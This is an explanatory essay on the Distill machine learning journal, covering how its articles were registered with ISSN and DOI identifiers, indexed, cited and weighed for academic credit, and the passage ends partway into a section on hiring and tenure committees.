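# Distill as an academic journal: registration, indexing, citation and academic credit

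## What was Distill, and why did it want to be a journal?

Distill was an online machine learning journal that volunteers ran from 2016 to 2021. It published interactive articles, many of them about what goes on inside neural networks. The founding editors were Chris Olah and Shan Carter, both then at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group. The first articles went up in the autumn of 2016, and the editors formally launched the journal on 20 March 2017, with backing from Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of the startup investor Y Combinator. On 2 July 2021 the editorial team announced a one-year hiatus, which has since become indefinite.

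A Distill article was a web page, often with diagrams that the reader could operate. In an early article on t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, readers can change the settings and see how the picture changes, which they could not do in a PDF. Michael Nielsen, a research fellow at Y Combinator and a member of the new journal's steering committee, complained in a launch-day post on Y Combinator's blog that the web was almost 30 years old but most academic journals were still stuck in the early 1900s (Nielsen, 2017, *Distill*). The founders also planned tools for making such articles and a prize for clear communication. Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped to fund the prize (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017, *Distill*), which was open to work from any venue.

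None of this strictly required a journal. People had already read Olah's blog articles more than two million times, and university courses used some of them. He stopped using the blog for his deep learning articles because of a problem that a large readership could not solve.

### Explanations that earned no credit

In the post announcing the move on his blog, colah (2017), Olah wrote that he had long worried that explaining other people's discoveries was second-rate work in a research field. He found that others also felt pressure to do something else. The journal would give explanation a venue, he wrote, "legitimizing it as a real academic contribution". In *Distill*, the announcement on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) added that traditional venues could not carry interactive figures, so the people who made them had no academically recognized place to publish them. Four years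 later, in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah said that a really good explanation on a blog usually did nothing for its author's chances of an academic job or a promotion.

This testimony comes from people with a stake in the matter, and neither launch post cites a survey or even one named case of a committee disregarding a good tutorial. The complaint is still plausible, and the founders had a theory of why the shortage of credit hurt everyone else too. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay published in Distill two days after the launch, presents a simple model of the effort involved. Suppose N researchers all try to follow one another's work. Each spends an effort *a* on explaining their own results and an effort *b* on understanding each colleague's. One person's total is then roughly *a* + *bN*, and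 the field's is *aN* + *bN*². The total effort spent on understanding therefore grows with the square of the field's size, while the effort spent on explaining grows only in proportion to it.

As a made-up example, if 100 researchers each spent ten more hours on an explanation, the field would spend 1,000 hours. If each better explanation saved every other researcher half an hour, the field would get back 100 × 99 × 0.5, or 4,950 hours. But each author would be spending ten hours to save time for other people. Olah and Carter called the accumulated shortfall of explanation "research debt". In their experience, good researchers just couldn't justify taking time away from new results. They also considered a less flattering cause, that researchers like their work to look difficult, but mostly set it aside. If they were right, researchers needed to get credit for explaining.

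Some authors already had a workaround, which was to write a conventional paper around their real contribution so that it could earn credit. *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, the text of Distill's front page, calls this the "proxy paper". The editors objected that it multiplied the effort and divided people's attention.

Blogs also posed a problem for co-authors. Olah wrote on colah that a personal blog will always give its owner far more credit than anyone else, and that a company's blog shuts out collaborators from elsewhere. Distill listed all the authors and their affiliations at the top, as an ordinary paper does. Its neutrality was open to question, though. In *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), an article in The Scholarly Kitchen, the publishing executive Kent Anderson examined the ten items then online and found that Google employees held 21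 of the 26 author credits. Google also owned the web domain, and Anderson could find no record of the "independent organization" that the founders had announced. An outside co-author was probably still better off on Distill than on Google's own blog.

In the interview, Olah called the journal an "adaptor" between unusual artifacts and the traditional academic system. The plan assumed that lack of credit was what held people back and that a journal could provide that credit, but by 2021 the editors believed neither.

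### How a work comes to count

Before an article on a web page can count toward a promotion, someone has to give it an identifier, an index has to include it, and a committee has to decide that it matters. Different people control these steps, and much of the argument about Distill's status comes from treating them as one.

An ISSN, or International Standard Serial Number, identifies a periodical as a whole. It has eight digits, the last of which is a check digit that software can recompute from the other seven. According to the ISSN International Centre's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the number contains no information about a publication's origin or contents. The Centre's guidelines for publishers allow ISSNs for newspapers, magazines, and some websites and databases. The Centre puts the total at 2.5 million, with more than 70,000 new ones a year. As Editage's *Why a journal's ISSN does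 not reflect its quality* points out, people mistake the number for a guarantee of quality so often that the Centre has to disclaim this on its own website.

Anderson criticized Distill's website for mentioning registration with the Library of Congress as if that lent the work some authority, when thousands of journals and magazines routinely complete the same clerical step. He was right that thousands do, but Nielsen had claimed only that Distill fitted into the scholarly publishing system "in standard ways".

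A DOI, or Digital Object Identifier, identifies a single article, as an ISSN identifies a periodical, and it also works as a link. If the article moves, the publisher updates the record so that the old DOI leads to the new address, as Crossref's *Display guidelines* explain. Crossref is the membership organisation through which most scholarly publishers register DOIs and deposit the details of their articles. Only members can create Crossref DOIs, according to Crossref's *Hello, members*, but in most cases Crossref accepts anyone whose work other researchers are likely to cite and who considers it part of the evidence trail. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025), a retrospective on the journal, lists the obstacles as fees, the upkeep of records and the need for stable hosting, all of which are harder for an individual to manage than for an institution. A determined blogger could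 have managed them, but a journal handles them once for all its contributors.

Some indexes are more selective than others about which journals they include. Google Scholar, Google's free search index of scholarly works, is the least selective, because software gathers the articles and no board judges the journal. Web of Science is a subscription index whose staff admit only journals that meet their criteria, so a journal with valid identifiers can still be missing from it. Some universities use Web of Science to evaluate their researchers.

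The indexes also supply the numbers. The impact factor belongs to a journal:

impact factor for 2018 = (citations in 2018 to the journal's items from 2016 and 2017) ÷ (citable items from 2016 and 2017)

A journal that published 20 citable items in those two years scores 5 if its items from that period received 100 citations. An author's h-index is the largest number *h* such that the author has *h* works with at least *h* citations each. Someone with five works that have 40, 12, 6, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 3, because the fourth work has only three citations. A blog post that the citation index does not list adds nothing to the author's h-index, however many people learned the subject from it.

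Once on the list, a work can still raise an h-index by at most one, even if it took half a year to make and 3,000 people cite it. Oderinwale objects that such metrics date from a time of conventional papers and do not accommodate interactive articles, and wants citation counts adjusted for the medium. An identifier would not resolve this objection, which is about how work is evaluated.

Nielsen promised that Distill articles would appear in Google Scholar, "which will help authors receive academic credit". Google Scholar's figures do carry considerable weight in practice, and one abstract in a listing by Digital Scholarship describes the Google Scholar citation count as "a unit of value that coordinates the scholarly economy". But the promise was rather hasty, because the editors could influence whether articles appeared there, while credit was up to the committees that evaluate researchers.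 Committee members can go by the h-index, ask where the work appeared, or read it.

### Peer review on GitHub

The editors ran the journal with strict rules and unusual tools. An author wrote the article as a web page and kept it in a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and track changes to it. Under Distill's submission rules, an editor first assessed the article, which took roughly one to four weeks, and then chose outside reviewers, who took one to three months. Reviewers wrote their comments as GitHub "issues", the discussion threads that programmers use for bug reports.

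The repository could stay private during review. On publication it became public and moved to the journal's own account along with the reviews, which anyone can still read. If a submission wasn't published, its authors could decide whether to share the reviews. Readers could still raise issues after publication, and if an author left a serious one unanswered, the journal might show it in the article's margin. Most conventional journals in 2017 offered nothing like this. Anderson was tempted to dismiss Distill as a corporate vanity journal but found the method intriguing.

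Distill built its founding aim into its reviewer worksheet. Reviewers gave eleven scores from 1 to 5. One was for the significance of the contribution, five were for communication (structure, writing, diagram style, diagram impact, and readability given the difficulty of the topic), and five were for scientific integrity, including how easily someone could replicate the results. A better explanation of a known result counted as a contribution.

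At first the editors coached authors as well as judging their work, because few researchers could both do the science and design the page. Coaching could take 20 to 80 hours per article, on top of a normal research job. In an August 2018 editorial, Distill (2018), the editors admitted that this had overloaded them and had given some authors a slow and indecisive review. They had also had to mentor people whose work they then had to accept or reject. From then on, their policy was to consider only complete submissions and to evaluate them as they stood. Practice seems to have changed less than the policy did, because in the notice that suspended the journal, Distill (2021), the editors still described feedback and mentorship as its largest function behind the scenes.

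The 2018 revision also dealt with conflicts of interest. Two months earlier, Anderson had found that 12 of the 26 author credits belonged to people who edited the journal. Editors already recused themselves from their own papers, but they had found replacements by asking the steering committee, and they needed replacements often. Under the new rules, they appointed an "acting editor", a researcher at arm's length from the authors, and named that person publicly if the article was published. This answered the formal objection but could not enlarge the pool of people who wanted to make this kind of article, which the editors conceded was small.

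The journal estimated that writing and illustrating an article to its standards often took more than 100 hours. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, a blog post about publishing in Distill, Greydanus (2020) recommended the experience but told authors to expect to spend about twice as long writing the article as they would a conference paper, and about twice the time again for review.

### Why Distill refused to be a companion blog

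Distill's dual submission policy mostly ruled out publishing the same work twice. The journal would consider only articles that differed substantially from anything formally published elsewhere, and it was cautious about work that had appeared informally. The editors explained that to make non-traditional publishing legitimate, Distill "must be perceived as a primary academic publication". They particularly wanted to keep it from looking like the "accompanying blog post" to a paper on arXiv, the preprint server where machine learning researchers post their PDFs.

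The policy makes sense under the founders' theory. If the same work also exists as a PDF, people can cite the PDF as a proxy paper instead of the interactive version in Distill, which becomes publicity for the PDF.

Authors bore the risk, especially those the journal hoped to help. Someone who doubted that a future hiring committee would recognise Distill could not reduce that risk by sending much the same work to a conference. An established researcher at Google could accept this, but a doctoral student had to risk months of work on a committee's opinion of a journal that had published only 12 papers by August 2018.

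## How were Distill's articles registered and made readable to indexes?

The editors began registering Distill before its formal launch. Its ISSN is 2476-0757, and the ISSN Portal's record, *Distill (San Francisco, Calif.)* (2017), dates from 27 February 2017, three weeks before the launch. A cataloguer at the American ISSN centre, part of the Library of Congress, had copied the title from the journal's website on 14 February. The place name in brackets distinguishes the journal from any other periodical called Distill. The cataloguer listed the publisher as "Distill Working Group", whose independence Anderson later questioned.

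The final 7 of the ISSN is the check digit. To recompute it, multiply the other seven digits by 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 in turn and add up the results:

(2 × 8) + (4 × 7) + (7 × 6) + (6 × 5) + (0 × 4) + (7 × 3) + (5 × 2) = 147

Dividing 147 by 11 leaves a remainder of 4, and 11 − 4 = 7. The test catches typing errors and nothing else.

The record gives Distill's publication dates as 2016 to 9999, where 9999 means the periodical is still being published. Cataloguers last changed the record in February 2021, five months before the editors suspended the journal, so the international register still lists Distill as a current publication.

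### Issue numbers from the calendar

According to Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians*, the editors published each article as soon as it passed review, then grouped each month's articles into an issue and each year's issues into a volume. The issue number is the month, and the volume number is the year minus 2015. The first issue in the record, for September 2016, is therefore volume 1, issue 9, and there were no issues 1 to 8. The hiatus notice, from July 2021, is in volume 6, issue 7.

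Distill numbered its issues by month and skipped months without articles. The editors list 33 issues for the 61 months from September 2016 to September 2021. A librarian who saw issue 4 of 2017 followed by issue 11 might well think that six issues were missing. The last issue listed, volume 6, issue 9, came out two months after the hiatus notice, which had exempted papers already under review.

Anderson found it odd that the first paper was dated six months before the journal's announcement. An innocent explanation is that Distill had operated informally for several months before it launched as a journal, as the editors mention in the 2018 editorial.

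### A DOI for everything

Crossref gives each member a prefix for its DOIs, and the member chooses what comes after the slash. Distill's prefix is 10.23915. For each item, the member sends Crossref a record containing the DOI, the web address it should lead to, and details such as the title, authors, date and journal. The member can also include the reference list, an abstract and the licence. Other indexes and library systems draw on these records.

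The journal's DOI is 10.23915/distill, and each article's DOI adds a serial number. The article on t-SNE is 10.23915/distill.00002, the editorial of August 2018 is 10.23915/distill.00013, and the hiatus notice is 10.23915/distill.00031. The last two are not research papers. Distill's rules allowed the editors to publish editorials and commentary without peer review if they marked them clearly. The editors gave these the same kind of DOI as everything else, so a DOI doesn't show whether an item was reviewed.

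The serial numbers also undercount the articles, because some articles were parts of a "thread" and shared its number. In 2020 the editors started a thread called Circuits, a collection of short invited articles and critical comments on the inner workings of neural networks. The thread as a whole (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020) has the DOI 10.23915/distill.00024, and one part of it, *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020), has the DOI 10.23915/distill.00024.001. The extra digits help human readers see the connection, but the DOI system treats everything after the slash as an arbitrary string and doesn't use it to link a part to its thread.

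Each part of a thread can therefore collect its own citations, which may suit authors whom committees judge by the h-index. But readers may cite the whole thread when they mean one of its parts.

### From the author's file to the index

A DOI record goes to Crossref, but Google Scholar mostly works from the article's own page. In its guide to writing an article, Distill asked authors to start the file with a block of "front matter" containing the title, a short description, and the authors and their affiliations. The references went into a second block in BibTeX, a format that machine learning researchers already used for their PDFs. To cite a work, the author typed a short tag containing its BibTeX key. The Distill template, the journal's open-source web code, turned the tag into a number that showed the full reference on hover, and built the list of references at the end of the article.

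While an author was drafting, the template rebuilt the page in the browser every time it loaded. On publication, the editors would "bake in" these changes so that the file itself contained the finished version. This helps indexing because a simple crawler reads a page's source without running its programs. The front matter in the guide's example has no DOI, volume or issue, so the journal had to supply those.

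The bibliographic details then go into citation tags, the hidden fields that indexes read. The fullest public description of these tags comes from Distill for R Markdown, a derived package that lets users of the statistical language R produce pages in Distill's style. The package's documentation, RStudio's *Referencing other works and creating citeable articles*, lists tags for the title, dates, authors and their institutions, and the author can add a journal, ISSN, volume, issue and DOI.

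Distill's pages and the R Markdown package share at least one unusual tag, `citation_fulltext_world_readable`. *html ingest notes* (2020), a set of working notes on an Internet Archive crawler, mentions Distill as an example of a site where this tag is empty, and the R Markdown documentation also shows it empty. Apparently the tag's presence is enough to mark the full text as open to everyone. The package's other tags probably follow Distill's closely too, but they are not a direct record of the tags on a Distill page.

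Google's guidelines require a title, at least one author and a publication date. For a journal article, Google also asks for enough detail to recognise a citation to it, normally the journal's name, the volume and issue, and the first page. In *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar*, Martin Monperrus lists the tags in the guidelines and some common tags that are missing from them. Google Scholar's support staff told him to regard the effect of the missing tags as undefined. The table applies his lists to the hiatus notice, using the tag names from the derived packages.

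| Tag | Value for the hiatus notice | Status in Google's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| `citation_title` | Distill Hiatus | required |
| `citation_author` | Editorial Team | required |
| `citation_publication_date` | 2021/07/02 | required |
| `citation_journal_title` | Distill | listed |
| `citation_issn` | 2476-0757 | listed |
| `citation_volume` | 6 | listed |
| `citation_issue` | 7 | listed |
| `citation_doi` | 10.23915/distill.00031 | not listed |
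| `citation_publisher` | Distill Working Group | not listed |
| `citation_fulltext_html_url` | the article's web address | not listed |

Google does not ask for an article's DOI, which Distill needed a Crossref membership to obtain. An article can have a DOI and be missing from Google Scholar, or appear there without a DOI.

Monperrus also cites a second-hand report that Google Scholar ignores the tags on any page that does not point to a PDF, though he calls his own advice a guess. Distill is a partial counterexample, because it published web pages instead of PDFs, and by 2018 its editors were counting its citations in Google Scholar.

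Google Scholar's crawler eventually finds a journal's site without the journal applying, according to a guide by Shuttleworth, Zheng and colleagues for journals that use the publishing software Open Journal Systems. The crawler then compares each article's tags with the article itself, and a wrong date or a reversed author name can keep the article out. Mistakes are slow to fix because Google updates the entries for indexed articles only about twice a year.

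Another tag, `citation_reference`, describes a work that the article cites. The page carries one for each entry in the bibliography, with the work's title, date, authors and sometimes DOI on a single line. An index can then credit the cited authors without having to parse a printed reference list. This tag isn't on Monperrus's list of official tags either, so it is unclear how much Google Scholar uses it.

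The software copies whatever the author typed, including typos. For example, the home page of Distill for R Markdown cites the journal, and the tag for that citation misspells Chris Olah's name as "Chirs Olah".

### What readers copied

For human readers, the template put a suggested citation and a BibTeX entry at the foot of the page. Here too the software did the work, and it sometimes shows. It took the last word of a name for the surname, so the hiatus notice is by "Team, Editorial" and Distill asks people to cite it as:

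Team, "Distill Hiatus", Distill, 2021.

The BibTeX entry adds the DOI and the web address, but no volume or issue. Anyone who copied only the suggested citation above it got no DOI either. Early articles included the DOI in the suggested citation, as the 2017 t-SNE article did.

The volume and issue numbers still appeared in other people's records. A bibliography on Pablo Stafforini's website lists *Zoom In* as "vol. 5, no. 3, 2020", which is correct for March 2020. It puts the DOI where page numbers would go, presumably because a web page has none.

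### The tags without the journal

Anyone can reuse Distill's template, including its metadata tags, because the code is on GitHub under a permissive licence. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, counted 131 forks (copies) of the repository in October 2024. Distill for R Markdown adds the tags automatically. In Quarto, a publishing system for technical documents, authors turn them on with the line `google-scholar: true`, according to Quarto's *Creating Citeable Articles*. Quarto also writes a `citation_reference` tag for every entry in the bibliography.

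An ordinary blogger can therefore give a post much the same hidden description as a journal article, even if the description is false. The R Markdown documentation includes a sample article from an imaginary "Journal of Data Science Software" with the DOI 10.23915/distill.00010, which belongs to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a Distill article. An author who copied the sample and forgot to change that line would be claiming somebody else's identifier. The sample's ISSN, 2490-1752, is invalid because its last digit, the check digit, should be X, the symbol for 10. Both identifiers were only placeholders, but they show that a tag can contain false information. Crossref at least controls who can create a DOI under a given prefix.

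DOIs have also become less exclusive to journals. In 2026 Crossref announced "blog" as a type of content that members can register, provided they maintain the content. When Distill launched, its founders had more reason than they would now to think that they needed a journal to get permanent identifiers.

### What registration proved

Olah made a stronger claim for registration than Nielsen had. Answering questions online at the time of the launch, he wrote that Distill had registered with the Library of Congress and Crossref in order to be a serious journal, and added, "In some senses, we're more legitimate than some notable venues." Anderson's complaint about clerical steps applies much more to Olah's claim than to Nielsen's.

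Olah did not say which venues he meant, but he was right in a narrow sense. David Rosenthal (2017), a co-founder of the digital preservation network LOCKSS, examined several Distill articles in a blog post, *Distill: Is This What Journals Should Look Like?* One of them cited a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, among the most prestigious venues in the field. Distill used DOIs, but Rosenthal could find no sign that the publisher of the conference's proceedings did. This also undermines the argument, because if a leading conference can do without DOIs, its standing must come from something else, and Distill could not acquire the same standing by having them.

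Anderson had the better case on authority, but he undervalued clerical steps. A reader commenting on his Scholarly Kitchen article described trying to help an author with a plagiarism complaint against a technology company's house journal. The journal had no ISSN, contact information or publication dates, it seemed to have closed, and nobody at the large technology firms would help. Someone with a complaint about a Distill article would at least know what was published, when, and under whose name.

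Anderson himself suspected that traditional registration and indexing were becoming less important. He wrote that if Google published a journal and also ran Google Scholar, indexing there might be enough "for all practical purposes". Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, replied that Distill was already taken seriously and that scholarly publications, not Distill, needed to adapt. He offered little evidence beyond saying that a Distill article had distracted him for a good fifteen minutes.

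### Keeping the articles online

A DOI is of little use once the article has disappeared, and a saved copy of an interactive article is of limited use if its diagrams no longer respond. As a test, Rosenthal loaded the t-SNE article and turned off his Wi-Fi. The examples still worked because the browser had downloaded all the code it needed, so in principle an archive could preserve the article as well as it could a PDF. Several other Distill articles passed the same test, including one with a small neural network that generates handwriting.

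The first copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine worked only partly, probably because the crawler had not collected every file. Webrecorder, another tool, captured a fully working version. Rosenthal warned that articles relying on a data centre for computing power or data would be impossible to preserve. By August 2018, several Distill articles linked to notebooks in which readers could rerun the experiments on remote servers. The notebooks could not run without those servers, though the articles' text and diagrams could survive.

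He also complained that Distill's reviews were on GitHub, which is not an archive, so nothing guaranteed their survival. He also objected that the journal's GitHub pages linked straight to its website instead of going through the DOI. If the website moved, the editors could redirect every DOI, but the direct links would break.

The editors planned to keep replicated copies of the data, rely on the Internet Archive for independent preservation, and perhaps join LOCKSS, in which libraries hold copies of the same publications and check them against one another. Olah said at the launch that they were looking into joining LOCKSS, and in 2018 Anderson found that they were still considering it. On the page for librarians, which lists issues up to September 2021, the editors still plan to "investigate joining LOCKSS" in the future. They seem never to have joined. The ISSN Portal's Keepers Registry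 shows which agencies archive a journal, and Distill's record in the portal lists none.

That leaves the Internet Archive, which tries to capture all open-access research on the public web, free of charge, but doesn't guarantee that its copies are complete. It had trouble with journals that didn't publish PDFs. According to the crawler notes, in December 2020 its catalogue listed as preserved only 253 of 1,056 works from *D-Lib*, another journal published as web pages. The engineers were then building tools to read such articles, and two of their test pages came from Distill.

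Olah had also said that even if the journal shut down, keeping it online indefinitely would be very cheap. The hiatus notice, *Zoom In* and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* were still on Distill's website in 2026, so their DOIs can lead to them if Crossref's records hold the right addresses. The site still needs maintenance, however. Shuttleworth and colleagues warn that frequent downtime or an expired security certificate can cause Google Scholar to drop a journal. Libraries can make their own copies of the articles, since the Creative Commons licence allows it and the editors have said they would be delighted.

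## Where were Distill's articles indexed, and how were they cited?

Nielsen had promised that Distill's articles would appear in Google Scholar, and they did. On its page for prospective authors, Distill listed Google Scholar indexing under "Scholarly Recognition", along with peer review and its registration with the Library of Congress and Crossref. It mentioned no other citation index there. Under "Impact", it said that tens of thousands of people read the articles, but it didn't mention citations.

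No board decides what goes into Google Scholar, so an author would have had to check other lists to find out whether anyone outside Distill had judged the journal worth including.

### The lists that included Distill

The ISSN Portal's record names nine places that index Distill. Cataloguers last changed the rest of the record in February 2021, but the list must be newer because it includes OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works that opened in 2022. OpenAlex gets much of its data from Crossref, so Distill's DOI records were probably enough for it to be included. According to OpenAlex's *New Features and Usage-Based Pricing*, the index holds about 480 million works, and anyone with an article's DOI can look up its entry for free. This is useful for counting citations, but inclusion in such a large index is not a mark of distinction.

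The other eight are a mixed group.

| Listing | What it is | What Distill's presence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Crossref | the DOI registry for most scholarly publishers | the editors registered DOIs |
| Title DOI | apparently a label for periodicals that have a DOI of their own | the journal as a whole has a DOI |
| ROAD | the ISSN International Centre's directory of open-access scholarly publications | cataloguers considered Distill scholarly and free to read |
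| Fatcat | the Internet Archive's catalogue of research publications | the Archive knows of the journal, but may not hold every article |
| Sudoc | the shared catalogue of French university libraries | the catalogue has a record for the journal |
| Mirabel | a French guide to where journals are available online | the guide has an entry for the journal |
| Wikidata | a database that anyone can edit | someone made an entry |
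| English Wikipedia | an encyclopedia that anyone can edit | someone wrote an article |

Only ROAD involves much of a judgement about what kind of publication Distill was, and its cataloguers do not assess the research.

A listing in Ei Compendex, a subscription index of engineering literature, would mean more because its owner, the publisher Elsevier, chooses what goes in. Distill was reportedly in it by July 2019, but the evidence is second-hand. It comes from MIAR (2015), a University of Barcelona database that shows which indexes include a journal. Distill's ISSN record doesn't list Compendex, so either MIAR was wrong or the record is incomplete.

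There is no sign that three better-known indexes ever covered Distill: Web of Science, Scopus (Elsevier's general citation index) and the Directory of Open Access Journals, which vets journals before listing them. The ISSN record lists none of them. This isn't proof, given the doubt about Compendex, but the editors would have had good reason to advertise a place in any of the three, and Distill's page for authors listed only Google Scholar. The editors may never have applied. They were volunteers and published only five items in 2017.

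Web of Science mattered most, because its owner, Clarivate, uses its data to calculate official impact factors. Distill seems never to have received one. Olah tried the formula while answering questions online at the launch, and got 1.5 (6 citations divided by 4 publications). He called the result really pessimistic, since the publications were only a few months old.

### Two lists of one editor's work

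Computer science also has its own free bibliography, dblp, which covers the field's main journals and conferences. It does not seem to include Distill. Its list of Chris Olah's publications, updated in April 2025, has 24 entries, none from Distill.

ML Anthology, a newer site that collects machine learning papers by venue, lists 21 publications on its page for "Olah, Chris", all from Distill. His conference papers are missing, probably because he signed several of them "Christopher" and the site treats that as another person.

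Of dblp's 24 entries, 19 are arXiv preprints and five are conference papers that are also listed as preprints, so the list contains 19 separate works. dblp and ML Anthology together list 40 works, and none appears on both sites. The 21 missing from dblp include nearly everything for which Olah was known as an editor and explainer.

Distill's articles have no abstracts, so ML Anthology's maintainers wrote their own summary for *Zoom In* and marked it as such. An index that covers a whole venue may not distinguish essays from research papers. ML Anthology's *Distill 2017* page, for example, lists *Research Debt*, an essay with no experiments, as one of the year's five papers.

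### The top 2% of journals

In August 2018 the editors reported that Distill's papers averaged 23 citations each in Google Scholar. They wrote that this would put Distill in the top 2% of journals in Journal Citation Reports, Clarivate's annual list of impact factors. The comparison doesn't really work, though the average was impressive for a journal less than two years old.

The editors averaged all the citations the papers had ever received, whereas an impact factor counts only the citations from a single year. For example, a 2017 paper cited 9 times that year and 14 times in 2018 would add 23 to a lifetime total, but only 14 to the numerator of the 2018 impact factor.

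The two measures also come from different databases. Google Scholar counts citations from preprints and theses, while an impact factor counts citations from works in Web of Science. If Web of Science covered half of the works that cited this imaginary paper in 2018, the 14 would fall to 7. The gap could be large in machine learning, where much of the literature is on arXiv. Glasgow Caledonian University's library warns in its guide for researchers, *journal metrics*, that unweighted metrics are not comparable across databases or disciplines.

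Some of the differences lowered Distill's average. Anderson had found ten items on the site in June 2018, so two of the 12 papers in the editors' average were probably no more than about two months old and had had little time to be cited. A 2018 impact factor would have left out everything published that year. The 12 also seem to include *Research Debt*, which Clarivate might not have counted as a citable item.

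A more serious weakness is that the average covers only 12 papers, so one or two heavily cited papers could raise it a lot. An average of 23 citations means 276 in total. If one paper had 150 of them, the other 11 would average about 11 each. The editors gave only the mean, so the actual distribution is unknown, but citations are usually concentrated in a few papers.

Large journals also have highly cited papers, but each one affects the average much less. Without the paper with 150 citations, Distill's average falls by half, from 23 to about 11. Removing the same paper from a journal with 1,000 papers and the same average would lower the figure only to about 22.9. The editors partly acknowledged this, calling the comparison "somewhat unfair" because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish mostly papers that have an impact.

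The figure shows that researchers were willing to cite articles that existed only as web pages. Even 11 citations each would have been a decent result for such new articles.

Citations were also a small part of the response to Distill. By the same date it had reached more than a million readers, or roughly 3,600 for every citation. Over 6,000 people, more than 20 for every citation, had opened the notebooks that let them rerun an article's experiments. They were about 3% of those who had viewed the articles with notebooks. A citation count leaves out any of them who never wrote a paper on the subject.

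Distill's 2021 hiatus notice discusses at length whether being a journal had been worthwhile, but it gives no citation figures.

### What a citation to Distill looks like

BibTeX, the reference format that Distill used, requires a type for each entry. A journal article is normally an `@article` with the journal's name, and a web page or software is often a `@misc`. Anyone citing a Distill article in BibTeX therefore has to choose between these types or copy an entry that someone else has written.

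ML Anthology's ready-made citation entries treat Distill as a journal. It has an `@article` entry, with "Distill" as the journal and the DOI, for *How to Use T-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016), which showed how easily readers can misinterpret the pictures t-SNE produces. It has similar entries for *Zoom In* and for *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which is about generating images that show what parts of a neural network respond to.

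A visualization group at MIT has an `@article` entry for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, also with a DOI, but its details are less reliable. The entry calls the journal "Distill Journal", and the group's page lists all seven authors as affiliated with MIT's computer science laboratory, although Olah and Carter wrote it at Google.

The web address in each of these entries leads to the site that supplied the entry, ML Anthology or the MIT group, instead of to Distill. Only the DOI leads to the article itself, so it had a practical use apart from prestige. Distill's own entry also included the article's address.

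Copying also spreads small errors. ML Anthology's entry has the method's name as "T-SNE" instead of "t-SNE", inside double brackets that stop BibTeX from changing the capitals. Anyone who uses the entry unchanged will print the mistake.

Researchers at Anthropic, the AI company where Olah now works, followed the same practice in at least one of their bibliographies. They cited Distill's 2021 *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* as a journal article, with its URL and DOI. In the same bibliography, an arXiv paper has "arXiv preprint" in place of a journal name, and a visualization tool on GitHub is listed as `@misc`.

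Most readers never see such distinctions, because a citation in the text of a paper is only a name and a year, or a number. In *t-viSNE*, a paper about a tool for checking t-SNE plots, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2020) discuss the t-SNE article and cite it as reference 14. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2025) cites it as "Wattenberg et al., 2016", in the same brackets as conventional papers. A blog post would be cited the same way, so citations like these are no evidence that Distill's journal status made a difference.

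The 2025 paper also shows that a citation is weak evidence of an article's effect. It cites Wattenberg and colleagues twice in one sentence, first for the point that t-SNE and the related method UMAP do not accurately represent the distances between points, and then for the observation that people often use these methods to compare clusters anyway. The paper confirms the misuse with a review of 136 papers, and also reports interviews with 12 researchers who often use such methods. Many researchers were still making the mistake nine years after Distill published a popular warning about it.

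All these examples come from people who keep careful records. A random sample of bibliographies would probably be messier and have fewer DOIs, since Distill's suggested plain-text citation stopped including the DOI.

### Would people have cited the articles anyway?

The journal may have increased citations by giving authors a proper reference to copy and by reassuring those who felt awkward about citing a blog. Its dual submission policy may also have helped, because it usually left people with no PDF to cite instead.

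But the articles had other advantages that would have attracted citations even to a well-made web page with no ISSN. Olah had a large readership before Distill existed, many of the authors worked at Google or OpenAI, the subject was growing very fast, and editors had put dozens of hours into some of the articles.

*World Models* (2018) is a poor test for comparing citations of Distill's articles with those of similar self-published ones. The editors gave it as an example in the hiatus notice when they praised David Ha and his collaborators, who used the Distill template to put articles on their own websites. But *World Models* was also on arXiv, and a version appeared at NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences, so its citations could owe as much to the PDF and the conference as to the website.

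The Transformer Circuits Thread is closer to Distill, though it is not a journal. Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic started this series of web articles in 2021, the year Distill stopped, and it continues Distill's work on circuits in much the same style. Here too, some articles also exist as PDFs, including *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and another article from that year on a mechanism called induction heads, both of which dblp lists as arXiv preprints. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both *Toy Models* and the t-SNE article.

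The Thread's first long article, from December 2021, is a better case. It gives a mathematical description of small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Its authors never put it on arXiv, but other researchers have cited it widely. So a web article of this kind can attract citations without a journal, at least when its authors are already well known. An unknown doctoral student might have needed the journal more, but neither series provides much evidence about that. Testing this would require comparing pairs of similar articles by similarly obscure authors, one in Distill and one outside it, and nobody seems to have done so.

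Journal status probably affected how people recorded citations more than whether they made them, and even its effect on recording was inconsistent. Olah's dblp page omits both the Thread's first article and everything he published in Distill, despite Distill's months of peer review. The page lists *Toy Models* because its authors uploaded an unreviewed PDF to arXiv.

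## Did hiring and tenure committees count a Distill article?

In July 2021 Distill's editors wrote that publishing in their journal did not much affect how seriously most institutions took unconventional work. They didn't name an institution or describe a hiring or tenure decision. Most of the other evidence is also indirect, including predictions academics made when the journal launched.

### What academics predicted in 2017

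Olah answered questions in an online discussion of the launch, where several people told him how universities would treat the journal, based on the departments they knew.

The most encouraging comment came from someone who sat on such committees, who wrote that a new kind of work needs at least one committee member who will fight for it, and promised to be that member for Distill if the work was good enough. Another commenter expected a new format to win acceptance as computer science conferences had. Most fields care more about journals, but computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and universities have learned to count it. The commenter saw no reason for Distill to do worse if it reviewed strictly and people cited its articles.

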